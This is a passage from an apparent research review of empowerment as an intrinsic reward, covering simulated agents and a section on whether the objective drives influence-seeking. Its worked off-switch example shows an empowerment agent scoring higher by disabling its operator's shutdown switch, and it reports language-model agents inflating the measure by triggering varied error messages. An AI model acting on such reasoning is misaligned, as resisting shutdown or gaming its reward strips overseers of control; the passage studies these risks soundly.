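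The upright position has high empowerment because gravity amplifies small pushes there. Near the top, gravity pulls the pendulum further in the direction it is pushed, while near the bottom it pulls the pendulum back. For a one-metre pendulum with all its weight at the tip, a push that changes its speed by 0.1 radians per second shifts it by 4.2 degrees after half a second if it started at the top, but by only 1.8 degrees if it started at the bottom. The noise is the same in both places, so the agent can produce more distinguishable outcomes from the top. Zhao and colleagues give the same explanation. In their three-step formula for the pendulum, the effect of the first push on the final speed contains the cosine of the angle, which is positive near the top and negative near the bottom.

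For a bicycle, a second reason is that a fall has the same effect on empowerment as death, so a dangerous lean lowers empowerment even before the bicycle falls.

Karl and colleagues got the same swing-up with continuous forces, using the decoder bound and adding up one-step values along the path. Their map of the values shows that the pendulum needs almost its maximum speed partway up and very little at the top, which makes a reward for this task awkward to write by hand.

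Their next test used a ball in a box whose walls absorb any force directed into them. The agent had to learn a model of the dynamics. It moved the ball to the middle, whereas a ball pushed at random tended to get stuck at the walls. It had no preference among central positions from which the ball couldn't reach a wall. Karl and colleagues then put four balls in the box, each choosing its own actions and carrying a laser rangefinder. These balls avoided the walls and one another, but stayed closer together than randomly pushed balls did. This closeness was partly due to the rangefinder, whose readings change more when another ball is near.

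A simulated two-legged robot, also trained with a learned model, learned to balance with empowerment as its only reward. The benchmark that supplies this robot normally rewards it for moving forward and has separate hand-written penalties for falling, tilting its head and using too much force. Empowerment discourages falling without a separate penalty, because a robot on the ground can do little except wave its legs. The evidence that the robot balanced is a series of still images, so it is hard to judge how reliably it did so.

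Zhao and colleagues compared their linear-Gaussian estimator with those of Karl and colleagues and of Mohamed and Rezende. Agents using any of the three moved the ball to the middle of the box, but only the linear-Gaussian agent consistently held the pendulum upright. Karl and colleagues had reported reliable swing-ups using exact equations for the pendulum, so the set-up may matter as much as the estimator. The linear-Gaussian agent could also swing the pendulum up from pairs of 64×64-pixel images alone.

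On a cart with a hinged pole, Zhao and colleagues compared empowerment with two task rewards, one that rose steadily as the pole approached upright and one given only within 18 degrees of upright. Empowerment reached a similar final result to both and learned about as fast as the first. This comparison is better evidence than a demonstration alone because it shows that a task reward would have added very little. They also trained the one-legged hopper on empowerment with a 64-step horizon. It kept its torso at standing height through a 200-step episode, while a hopper taking random actions fell over, though random actions are a weak baseline.

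Except in the experiments with learned models, the agent had the rules from the start. Jung and colleagues also made it learn the pendulum's dynamics as it acted. It needed three episodes of 500 steps to settle into its final behaviour. RMAX, a standard algorithm that explores an unknown environment while optimizing a stated cost, needed 23 episodes with its coarsest grid and 165 with its finest. By the stated cost, RMAX did somewhat better in the end, at about 78 to 56. The difference in speed is hard to attribute to empowerment, because the empowerment agent used a smooth regression that generalizes from a few samples, while RMAX had to visit the cells of its grid one by one. The empowerment agent also gave extra credit to actions whose results it could not yet predict, so its exploration did not come from empowerment alone.

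Upright is also the position people wanted for these machines. Jung and colleagues describe all three as survival tasks, and note that an agent maximizing empowerment would still bring the pendulum to the top even if someone wanted it held at a slant. For each machine, they looked for the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect, and they set the noise by trial and error. With too little noise, every action sequence seems to have a distinct outcome, and with too much, none does. The desired behaviour therefore partly influenced the agent through these settings, even though it was not in the reward.

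### Walls against lava, and escape from a predator

Mohamed and Rezende tested whether the same reward would lead an agent to protect itself from threats. The agent saw an image of a maze in which lava spread from a source, and touching the lava reset the agent. It could lay bricks or move. It estimated five-step empowerment with the variational method described earlier and chose the action with the best expected result one step ahead.

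The lava eventually fills the maze, so the agent can protect itself only by walling off one of the corridors, which it did. It also bricked itself in safely when the whole world was a single corridor. The reward had no term for lava or walls, but lava removes places the agent could reach within five steps, and a brick in the right place preserves them.

The predator experiment used continuous physics. The agent and the predator were spheres rolling on a surface, and the agent could push itself in any direction. If the predator caught it, the agent reappeared at a random location. Because that location didn't depend on the agent's earlier actions, action sequences that ended in capture added little to empowerment. Estimated empowerment was highest away from the predator, and the agent learned to escape.

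In a third environment with two rooms, a key and a locked door, estimated empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door.

These are selected runs. Mohamed and Rezende do not compare the agent with one trained on another reward, and they give no survival rates. The behaviour still suggests that the estimates ranked the agent's immediate options sensibly, although there were no exact values to check them against.

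### Agents that rebuild their world

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) put an agent in small three-dimensional grid worlds modelled on the game Minecraft. The agent had 12 possible actions: walk in one of four directions, pick up or put down a block in any of the six neighbouring cells, destroy the block it was carrying, or wait. It could carry only one block at a time, and unsupported blocks stayed in the air.

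The horizon was 15 steps, which allows about 15 quadrillion action sequences. For each possible next action, the agent simulated 1,000 random sequences in an exact copy of the world and counted the different locations where they ended. It estimated empowerment as the logarithm of this count and took the action with the highest estimate. Only the agent's own location counted as an outcome, so a change to the blocks affected the estimate only if it changed where the agent could go.

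In the first experiment, Salge and colleagues put agents with three different bodies on top of a column of earth, 3 by 3 cells wide and 5 deep, with three empty levels above the earth. Each agent acted for 1,000 turns:

| Body | What the agent usually did |
|---|---|
| Can climb one block | Dug down, then used the blocks to build staircases to the upper levels |
| Can fly | Removed the earth along the middle and often left the corners standing |
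| Cannot climb | Left the ground as it was and stayed on top |

The rule for choosing actions was the same in all three cases. The climber can use blocks as steps, but for the flyer they are only obstacles. Salge and colleagues also estimated how much empowerment each finished world would give the other bodies. The climber had more empowerment in the world it had built than the flyer would have had there, and the flyer had more in its own world than the climber would have had.

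Empowerment looks less useful for the agent that could not climb. Digging down would reduce this agent's options because it could never get back up. But its empowerment score included every place it could reach by digging, even though it would never use those options. Salge and colleagues mention a proposed fix, "sustainable empowerment", which counts only states from which the agent can return.

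In the second experiment, a stream of lava divided a world of 5 by 6 by 5 cells. Any agent in a cell next to lava died and could no longer move. The agent usually took a block from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side. Nearly every agent did this straight away. The agent never planned the bridge as a whole, because it only compared the states one action ahead. Salge and colleagues explain that picking up the block gave the agent more options, and later placing it over the lava gave it even more.

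In the third experiment, lava started in one corner and spread every five turns. At first the agent barely reacted, because the lava cut off only a few locations and every option left it able to reach a similar number. Once the lava cut off noticeably more, the agent usually responded in one of three ways. Most often it placed a block at the lava's level and stood on it as an island. The next most common response was to dig a hole, cover the opening and tunnel underground. In other runs it stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. All runs began identically, so the differences came from the random sampling of action sequences. No agent died in about 50 trials.

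That record is less impressive than it sounds, because the agent could simulate exactly where the lava would flow. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that a large penalty for touching lava would also have kept an agent alive. More interestingly, the same reward also produced tunnels, bridges and staircases, which would otherwise have needed rewards of their own. The islands were a poorer solution than the tunnels. Some were a single block, on which the agent stood and did nothing for the rest of the run. A larger refuge may have been possible earlier, but the agent chose each action by looking only one step ahead, so it could not plan for it.

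### SEE in Craftax-Classic

Ji and colleagues also tried SEE, their method for reaching states from which many skills work, in Craftax-Classic, a much larger world. The player sees only part of the map, has to eat, drink and sleep, and can be attacked by zombies and skeletons. It has 17 actions, including moving, gathering, crafting and fighting. The game's designers defined 22 achievements, such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe, but SEE received no reward for them.

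After a billion steps of training, SEE completed 7 to 8 of the 22 achievements per episode. With the same amount of training, the best earlier result for an intrinsic reward was about 5.5. SEE's result comes from five training runs, each tested in 128 random worlds, so luck is unlikely to explain it. The average empowerment estimate and the number of achievements both rose during training.

The count covers a whole episode, in which the agent seeks empowerment for 100 steps and then carries out a randomly drawn skill for up to 900 more. In one episode that Ji and colleagues show, the agent collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword during the first phase. They then ran several skills from that same point. Across these runs, the agent made a pickaxe, planted a sapling, collected stone, built a furnace, slept and defeated an enemy. Ji and colleagues describe the first phase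 as accumulating empowerment and the second as spending it.

The agent seeks materials because its reward measures control over its inventory. Suppose it stands at a crafting table with enough wood for one tool. It can keep the wood, make a sword or make a pickaxe, so it has three possible inventories, or 1.58 bits of empowerment. If it has no wood and none is within reach, it has one possible inventory and 0 bits. Gathering wood and staying near a table are therefore worthwhile even if the agent never makes the tool. A dead agent cannot change its inventory, so survival is worthwhile too, and the trained agents learned to avoid or kill zombies and skeletons.

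Early in training, agents also enclosed themselves with plants and crafting tables, which Ji and colleagues call building a house. They report that this happened at night, when enemies appear, so the agents may have been protecting themselves. But the skills earn reward for producing different inventories, and placing a sapling or a table uses up items, so some of the building could be a side effect of using materials in different ways. A run without enemies would help to separate the two explanations.

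Ji and colleagues compare SEE with an agent whose only reward was 1 point for every step it stayed alive. That agent learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting, so SEE's tools are unlikely to be just a by-product of staying alive. Ji and colleagues give no figures for this comparison, so it is unclear how much the two agents differed in survival or simple crafting.

Choosing the inventory as the thing to control weakens the result more, because it steers learning towards items, which many of the achievements require. The comparison with earlier methods therefore doesn't separate the benefit of empowerment from the benefit of choosing these 12 variables. The 22 achievements also reflect the designers' idea of progress, and an agent could gain a lot of control in ways that don't count towards any of them.

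The comparison has two smaller problems. First, the step count leaves out the extra skills that SEE runs from copied states to train its decoder, so a billion counted steps took about 1.9 billion steps of simulation. Second, at a billion counted steps, the correction that turns SEE's score into a lower bound on empowerment had reached only 0.4 of its full weight. Agents with no correction completed even more achievements, as described earlier. The number of achievements is therefore good evidence that SEE explores and crafts, but weaker evidence that it does so by maximizing empowerment.

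The evidence for particular behaviours is weaker than the evidence for the count. The main examples of tool use, building and fighting come from one training run. Ji and colleagues also show selected stills of building from the other four runs, so building was not limited to one run. They do not report how often agents built anything or whether building helped them survive.

### An ant, a ball and three blocks

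Ji and colleagues also tested SEE on three simulated robot tasks, comparing it with the methods of Zhao and colleagues and of Mohamed and Rezende. In two tasks, a four-legged ant shares a closed arena with a ball. In the third, BuilderBench, a robot gripper starts far from three blocks in a corner. Each agent had 100 steps to seek empowerment, and SEE then ran its skills for another 300 steps.

| Task and measured variables | SEE | Zhao and colleagues' method | Mohamed and Rezende's method |
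|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: all 42 state variables | Walks to the middle of the arena and stays | Hardly moves | Hardly moves |
| AntSoccer: the ball's position | Walks to the ball, and its skills kick or dribble it in different directions | Reaches the ball only sometimes, and can kick it into a corner | Mostly stays still |
| BuilderBench: positions of three blocks | Moves behind the blocks and stays, and its skills knock them in different directions | Disturbs the blocks but does not stay close | Disturbs the blocks but does not stay close |

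SEE behaved this way consistently across five training runs, each tested in 128 randomized worlds. Kicking the ball into a corner is a mistake for an agent that seeks control over the ball, because the walls then limit where the ball can go.

The two older methods may not have been at their best. Mohamed and Rezende never published their code, and Zhao and colleagues published only part of theirs, so Ji and colleagues wrote the missing code themselves. They checked both versions on the pendulum and the ball in a box. Their version of Zhao and colleagues' linear-Gaussian method found the high-scoring states in both cases. Their version of Mohamed and Rezende's method found them in neither, although the method had worked for the ball in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Because this version had already failed on the pendulum, it was unlikely to work on the ant.

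Both older methods also measure open-loop empowerment, with fixed plans of 100 actions for one and 30 for the other, while SEE's skills can react to what the agent observes. SEE's advantage may therefore come partly from measuring a more useful kind of empowerment and only partly from estimating it better.

It is also not certain why the ant goes to the middle. Ji and colleagues attribute it to the walls, which limit what the ant can do near the edge. But in that task the ball lay only 1.5 metres beyond the centre and its position was among the 42 variables, so the ant may also have gone there because it could then reach the ball. In AntSoccer the ball started at the centre and the ant began most of the way there, so moving towards the ball again meant moving away from the walls. The ant's behaviour in AntSoccer is more informative, because it used different skills to kick the ball in different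 directions, which only makes sense for an agent that controls the ball.

### Settling beside an easy object

An agent rewarded only for empowerment could stay in a small, useless area that offers many states to switch between. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* derives this from the formula for mutual information, which rewards having many different states to choose from, even if they are all close together.

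An agent on open ground that can reach 841 cells in 20 steps has an empowerment of 9.7 bits. If the same agent stands in front of a row of 20 switches and can flip or leave one at each step, it can produce over a million different settings, or 20 bits. It would need a horizon of more than 700 steps to get that much from walking. If the agent can see the switches, it should therefore stay beside them indefinitely, even if they are not connected to anything.

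Testing this prediction would require giving an agent a choice between a trivial object with many settings and a richer part of the world, and none of the experiments above did so. The nearest observed behaviour is in SEE, where the gripper moves behind the blocks and stays there, and the ant stays near the ball. In both cases the researchers had chosen the object as the only thing worth controlling, so the agent did what they hoped for.

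Other unhelpful behaviour has already appeared. The agent that could not climb stayed on top of its column because of holes it could dig but never would, and one version of SEE's ant hardly moved because tiny changes in its joints were enough to tell its skills apart. The ant's case is close to that of the switches, except that the easily controlled object is its own body. The noise and the choice of variables that Ji and colleagues use can reduce the reward for such behaviour, but neither would stop an agent from earning reward with a row of switches whose settings were clearly visible and among the variables measured.

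*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* proposes changing the environment instead, by limiting resources so that an agent cannot stay in one comfortable spot. An agent that runs out of energy beside the switches would have to leave them to find more. The proposed experiments would need to test whether it then does anything more interesting than fetch food and return.

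## Does the objective make an agent seek influence?

In the experiments so far, agents gathered wood, fought off zombies and stayed close to things they could move. This is harmless in a game, but a more capable agent with the same reward might use money, electricity and other people the way these agents used wood and crafting tables.

Empowerment has been linked to influence since Klyubin and colleagues introduced the measure in 2005. They argued that the measure was natural, using examples that included high status among chimpanzees, which brings a wider choice of mates, and money, which lets people do more things. As part of the same argument, they gave a rule of thumb for anyone who doesn't know what to do, which was to "choose actions leading to higher status, more power, money and control".

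The argument that an agent trained on empowerment will seek influence has four steps:

1. The reward rises with the number of outcomes the agent can reliably bring about.
2. Resources, survival and freedom from interference usually add such outcomes.
3. A capable learner finds this out.
4. The reward has no term for what other people lose.

Anyone who accepts all four should expect the agent to collect resources, protect itself and resist interference, at other people's expense if necessary. The argument does not require the agent to be hostile or its designers to have made a coding mistake.

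### An agent with an off switch

Suppose an agent has 3 bits of empowerment at every step and a discount factor of 0.9. After each step there is a 10% chance that its operator shuts it down for good, which leaves it with no empowerment. If the agent leaves the switch alone, each further step counts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 times as much as the one before, once for the discount and once for the chance that the agent is still running. The total is

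3 + 3 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.81² + … = 3 / 0.19 ≈ 15.8

The agent could instead spend one step disabling the switch. Say the switch is in a cupboard where the agent controls nothing, so that step earns no reward, and that the switch stops working at once. The total is then

0 + 3 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.9² + … = 27

The agent does better by disabling the switch. If the operator could still use it during that one step, the total would be 24.3, which is still well above 15.8. Other changes to the example can reverse the preference:

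| Change to the example | Leave the switch | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 27 |
| Discount factor of 0.5 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 1% chance of shutdown per step | 27.5 | 27 |
| Operator's tools give 6 bits, but only while the switch works | 31.6 | 27 |
| Same tools, and the agent can keep them | 31.6 | 54 |

With a 10% risk of shutdown, the agent's preference changes at a discount factor of about 0.76. An agent with a lower discount factor leaves the switch alone because the step lost by disabling it outweighs the later safety. The tools give the agent a reason to leave the switch alone only as long as it depends on the operator for them.

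Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, finds a similar threshold for an AI that can only give advice. The advisor earns approval in each round, and some of its messages, such as flattering ones, make the user more likely to follow its advice later. In one worked example, the best strategy never builds this reliance in a 15-round session but does in a 16-round session. The advisor is rewarded for approval rather than empowerment, but in both examples gaining influence increases total reward only when the horizon is long enough.

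Any reward of 3 per step would give the same totals in the off-switch example, so a robot that earned 3 points per step for collecting cans would also get 15.8 or 27. Empowerment differs from other rewards in that it can't be negative and is zero after shutdown, so shutdown is never better than carrying on. An agent that maximises empowerment also never finishes its job, whereas a robot rewarded for delivering one cup of coffee gains nothing from staying on afterwards.

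### Skills, sensors and toys

The argument that the objective makes an agent seek influence applies to agents that maximize potential empowerment. Most skill-learning methods do not reward agents for reaching states with more options, so agents trained with them have no reason to gather resources before a skill begins.

A skill-learning agent may still have a reason to avoid shutdown, depending on when it receives its reward. DIAYN gives a reward at every step. With eight skills that the decoder always identifies, that reward is 3 bits per step, and the agent faces the same choice between 15.8 and 27 as before. Variational Intrinsic Control rewards only the final state, so shutdown reduces the reward little if the decoder can still identify the skill from the state where the agent stopped.

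An agent with limited sensors gets no direct reward for changes it can't perceive, but it may still make them to gain control over what it can perceive. In the block worlds of Salge and colleagues, only the agent's own location counted as an outcome, yet the agent built staircases, bridged lava and dug shelters. Similarly, a robot rewarded only for control over its location could find money useful for buying tickets, even though its bank balance would not count as an outcome.

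Shortening the horizon of the empowerment measure also limits influence-seeking less than it seems to, because the discount factor sets a second horizon. An agent rewarded for its control over the next five steps gets no immediate reward for what it could do in a thousand steps. But if its discount factor is close to 1, it can still increase its return by travelling a long way to a state where its five-step empowerment is higher.

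An agent with five actions and a five-step horizon can have at most 11.6 bits of empowerment. A toy that displayed its last five actions would give it all 11.6 bits, so it would have nothing to gain from money, allies or a larger territory.

However, it would have more to lose from shutdown. At 11.6 bits per step, leaving the switch alone is worth 61 and disabling it is worth 104. A toy can remove the agent's motive to acquire more without removing its motive to protect what it has. Other agents can also have a higher ceiling, because longer horizons raise it and continuous actions with very little noise can raise it much further.

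Below the ceiling, the logarithm makes an agent cautious about gambling for more empowerment. Doubling the number of outcomes adds 1 bit, whether from 8 to 16 or from a million to two million. If an agent with E bits could permanently double its outcomes at some risk of immediate shutdown, the gamble would raise its expected empowerment only if the risk were below 1/(E + 1). That limit is 25% for an agent with 3 bits and under 5% for one with 20. The agent still has an incentive to seek more control, since each new object that it can control independently may double the number of outcomes again.

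### Would the agent find this out, and who would lose?

The evidence that learners discover the value of resources and survival comes from games and small simulations. SEE's agents gathered materials and avoided enemies without any reward for either, and earlier agents protected themselves from lava and predators. These results support the argument, but the designers had already put useful resources and deadly threats within easy reach. None of the experiments included an operator who could switch the agent off or a person whose interests it could harm, and none involved a long plan for acquiring influence.

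An agent also learns only from its experience or its model of the world. If nobody shuts it down during training, and it has no other way to know that shutdown is possible, it has no reason to disable the switch. Agents that look one step ahead may miss the benefit of disabling it even if they know about the switch, because the first step towards it brings no reward. A planner with broad knowledge of the world would have neither limitation and would plausibly work out the advantage, but these experiments do not show this.

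An agent can gain influence without anyone else losing it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and would all defer to anyone who asked for something else, so each has complete power over the order. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer, because one person can then get their way only if the others can't prevent it.

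People can also add to an agent's options. A shopkeeper who fills any order makes more outcomes available than an unstaffed shop with a few things left on the shelves. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's similar point that disempowering people might close off options by leaving an agent fewer others to interact with. An empowerment agent could therefore have reasons to keep people around and cooperative. It would have no reason to leave them any freedom that didn't also serve its own control, unless a designer rewarded it for their empowerment instead of its own.

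### Power as a goal and power as a means

Most arguments that AI systems will seek power start with agents that have some other goal. The *instrumental convergence* thesis, which Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed between 2008 and 2012, holds that some things are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. The usual examples are survival, resources, information and keeping one's goals unchanged. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

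Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power may help with many goals, that agents with many different goals may therefore pursue it, and that they may pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money, for example, would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

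An agent whose only goal is empowerment would probably pursue power, not just benefit from it, because its reward measures power and it has no competing goal. Concluding that this would lead to catastrophe requires a separate argument about how capable the agent is, how far its sensors and actions reach, and whether it could get more control by overpowering people than by working with them.

### POWER

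Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave instrumental convergence a mathematical form. They measure an agent's power in state s by how well it could do, on average, across many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [ V_R(s) − R(s) ]

Here V_R(s) is the highest discounted return the agent can get from s under R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

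Suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, all values equally likely, and the agent can move to any of n states in one step and stay there. POWER is then the expected value of the highest of n rewards, which is n/(n + 1). One-step empowerment in the same situation is log₂ n:

| States within reach | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (shutdown) | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
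| 8 | 0.89 | 3 bits |
| 1,024 | 0.999 | 10 bits |

Both measures rank the four situations in the same order, but they differ in how much additional options increase them. For an agent with an ordinary goal, going from 8 states to 1,024 adds 0.11 to POWER, while escaping shutdown with 8 states to choose from adds 0.39. For an empowerment agent, the first change adds 7 bits and the second adds 3. In this example, an agent that seeks power as a goal has a much stronger reason to keep acquiring options than one that seeks power as a means.

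Turner and colleagues also prove results about most reward functions. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down or enter a room with two states and stay in either one. Take any three different rewards and assign them to the shutdown state and the two states in the room. In four of the six possible assignments, the highest reward is in the room, so avoiding shutdown is the best choice. The general theorems make the same kind of comparison in larger environments. If one part contains a copy of another, then for most assignments of rewards the agent has at least as much POWER in the larger part.

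### Which criticisms carry over to empowerment

Thorstad objects that counting value assignments gives only weak evidence about any actual agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would give a possible set of values, but not necessarily one he could easily have had. Upbringing and learning make some values more likely than others, and so does an AI system's training. Most assignments favour avoiding shutdown, but that doesn't show that a trained agent will probably avoid it.

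This objection does not apply to an agent trained on empowerment, because its reward is not drawn at random; the designer wrote one that is low after shutdown. POWER depends on the distribution over reward functions, and a distribution that rewards only shutdown gives the shutdown state the most POWER. Empowerment needs no such distribution, although the designer still has to choose the sensors, the actions and the horizon.

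What the agent ends up pursuing can still differ from its reward. Thorstad describes an experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. An agent trained on empowerment might likewise learn to stay near crafting tables, and keep doing so where tables were useless. This could make it less dangerous than an agent that pursued empowerment itself, or dangerous in some other way. Thorstad thinks such errors become less likely as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments. If so, an empowerment agent would pursue empowerment more faithfully as it improved.

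He also points out that language models understand human values well enough to reject harmful readings of an instruction. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused for the right reasons. An agent trained from scratch on empowerment learns no such values. Experiments would be needed to find out how much of its earlier values an existing language model would keep after further training on empowerment.

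In another objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move freely within it but can never leave. By Turner and colleagues' theorems, most reward functions favour entering. If that is right, designers can make agents harmless by offering them a Dreamland. This may seem absurd, because a sophisticated agent would value all these states about equally. If so, counting states is a poor guide to behaviour in general, including around shutdown.

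If the agent can tell 1,024 kinds of sheep-counting apart and switch between them at will, Dreamland gives it 10 bits of empowerment, however alike the states are. Although it sounds absurd, the agent should therefore enter Dreamland unless it can get more empowerment elsewhere. But Dreamland runs on a computer, so an agent that expected its operator to turn the computer off would have a reason to disable the switch before entering, just like the agent with the display.

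Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He considers an agent whose goals are unknown, so every outcome is equally likely to be the one it likes best. If one position allows everything another does and more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more options. Survival usually fits this pattern, because a living agent can choose to do nothing, with roughly the same result as being dead. Free information fits it too, since the agent can always ignore what it learns.

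The trouble is that most choices open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions predicts the choices of agents with unknown goals. His proof uses a pair of options, shown here for eight outcomes. With one option, the agent can exclude an outcome of its choice, and the other seven are then equally likely. With the other, it can give an outcome of its choice a probability of 0.3, and the rest have 0.1 each. An outcome the agent likes is worth 1 and any other is worth 0:

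| | Exclude one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes seven of the eight outcomes | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Empowerment | 0.19 bits | 0.15 bits |

Which position is more powerful depends on what the agent wants. An agent that is easy to please wants to exclude the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants to favour the one good outcome. Empowerment assigns each position a number of bits, so an agent trained on it should choose to exclude here. Tarsney's result therefore doesn't limit predictions about this agent, but it does mean that one can't use empowerment to predict what agents with other goals will do.

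Oberman describes both POWER and empowerment as ways of assigning a number to a set of reachable futures. The two measures can disagree about a pair of sets only when neither set contains the other. Tarsney adds that his result matters less for an agent with a good chance of nearly absolute power, since being able to bring about almost anything is attractive whatever the goal. He expects instrumental convergence to be a weaker guide in a world like today's, where nobody has such power and seeking it has substantial downsides. An empowerment agent would pursue small gains in control in either world, as long as the gains outweighed the downsides.

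### Adding a task reward or a penalty

Few designers would want empowerment to be an agent's only objective. Leibfried and colleagues combine it with a task reward in a single sum:

α × task reward + β × empowerment

They try two forms of the second term. The first rewards the agent for taking actions that can be inferred from its next state, which is effective empowerment over one step. For the second, the agent first learns each state's empowerment, then receives it as a bonus for being in that state. They expected the empowerment term to help most early in training, while the agent is still bad at the task. On simulated robots, their agents did better at first than standard model-free methods and ended at a competitive level.

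A task reward doesn't by itself remove the incentive to disable an off switch. If the agent earns 3 bits and 3 task points at every step, with equal weights, both totals double, to 32 for leaving the switch and 54 for disabling it. Shutdown now ends the task reward too. A task that ends, or a direct penalty for touching the switch, would change the preference. In the original example, the penalty would have to exceed 27 − 15.8 = 11.2. The designer would also have to think of every other way to avoid shutdown, such as locking the door or talking the operator out of it.

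Garg and colleagues took another approach and gradually reduced the empowerment term to zero during training. The agent could keep habits it learned before then, but continued training on the task reward leaves time to correct those that interfere with the task.

*Attainable utility preservation* is a more general penalty, which *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyses together with POWER. It lowers the agent's reward when an action changes how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing, so nobody has to list the forbidden actions. Suppose one of these other goals gives 1 point for every step the agent is running. The agent could score 5.3 points on it by leaving the switch alone and 10 by disabling it, so the penalty for disabling it is proportional to the difference, 4.7. If the penalty's weight is above about 2.4, the penalty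 exceeds the gain of 11.2 from disabling the switch, and the agent leaves it alone.

This penalty suits agents that have a task. Combined with an empowerment reward, it works against the objective, because moving to a state with more options usually also changes how well the agent could pursue other goals. A strong penalty would stop the agent from disabling the switch, but could also stop the agent from picking up a key or walking to the middle of a room.

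The two aims are hard to separate. The same work models an agent that has to act for an unknown length of time before it learns its reward. Until then, the best policy trades off average reward against POWER. Researchers recommend empowerment for a similar situation, preparing for tasks that nobody has specified yet. Some power-seeking is good preparation in such cases, so the designer has to decide how much to allow and in which parts of the world.

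### Does every ideal agent maximize empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make the much broader claim that AIXI and Self-AIXI agents maximize empowerment even though their designers reward them for something else. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment and plans perfectly for reward. Self-AIXI is a version that learns by predicting its own actions instead of searching through every plan. If the claim is right, ideal agents in general would have an intrinsic drive to seek power, in addition to seeking it because it helps them get reward.

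The argument rests on one equation:

variational empowerment = empowerment − Σ D(π* ‖ ζ)

where π* is the optimal policy, ζ is the agent's prediction of its own actions, and the sum runs over the steps of an action sequence. As Self-AIXI learns, its predictions approach the optimal policy and the KL divergence falls to zero. The left-hand side therefore rises to meet the first term on the right, and Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent has maximized its empowerment.

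However, closing this gap makes the estimate exact but doesn't make the quantity it estimates large. Suppose two buttons reliably produce two different colours, and the agent earns a point whenever it presses button A. A perfect learner always presses A, so it predicts its own actions exactly and the divergence is zero. But its actions transmit 0 bits, when the buttons would allow 1. If the best reward were in a cell with no exit, the same learner would enter the cell, where even its potential empowerment would be zero.

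The equation has a second problem. In the variational bound, the gap is between the decoder and the posterior, which both depend on the outcome. Hayashi and Takahashi replace these with two policies, which choose actions before the outcome is known. An agent can get better at predicting its own choices without getting better at choosing actions with different effects.

The paper also compares two regions that offer the same short-term reward and says that an agent seeking empowerment would prefer the one with more possible actions. That is true if the agent has an empowerment reward. An agent that maximizes only its task reward would prefer that region only if the extra actions might lead to more reward later, which is instrumental convergence again. The paper contains no experiments and assumes unlimited computation, and its main claim does not follow from its derivation.

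### Measuring language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured empowerment in language models that use websites and software tools, without training any of them to increase it. They estimated effective empowerment, which is how much information an agent's next action gives about a later state, given the current one. One neural network scores how well the current text and the action together match a later text, and another scores how well the current text alone matches it. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores. In two small text games, it ranked states much as exact calculations did.

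The estimate often rose with performance. When agents in one game could not reason step by step before acting, their estimated empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 and they earned much less reward. Song and colleagues then compared four models on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Models with higher empowerment tended to earn more reward on three of the four sites, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the fourth, a shop, there was no clear relationship. Song and colleagues suggest that reasoning about prices, rather than the ability to navigate, limited performance there.

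Two exceptions affect how the measure should be interpreted. On a simulated copy of Reddit, one model left for outside websites in 40% of its attempts, which raised its empowerment but did not help it complete its tasks. In a test of customer service for a shop, smaller models made up many kinds of invalid commands and got many kinds of error message back. These errors counted as control because they depended on the commands. An agent trained on this estimate could therefore earn reward by triggering varied error messages.

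The result closest to influence-seeking comes from an experiment in which Song and colleagues changed an administration website so that an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could do its work. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. The second figure is negative only because of estimation error. The difference was clear for passwords but not for usernames, which makes sense because a username alone doesn't give access.

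This shows that the measure can detect when an agent gains access without a list of such moments prepared in advance. The tasks required the model to log in, so the result doesn't show that it sought access for its own sake. A monitor based on the measure would react to authorized and unauthorized logins alike. Song and colleagues note that the measure does not capture indirect influence over what other agents believe and decide, so it could miss persuasion. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025 and are far behind current ones.

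No widely used AI system appears to have empowerment as its training objective, though a company could train a product this way without disclosing it. The measurements on language models show how much control those models had, but don't identify the rewards used to train them. In October 2026, Ji and colleagues wrote that no stable method for maximizing empowerment had yet scaled to large environments, and the largest test of their own method was a survival game. For now, the argument about influence concerns what the objective would do in a much more capable agent.

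## Empowerment among several agents and as a goal for assistants

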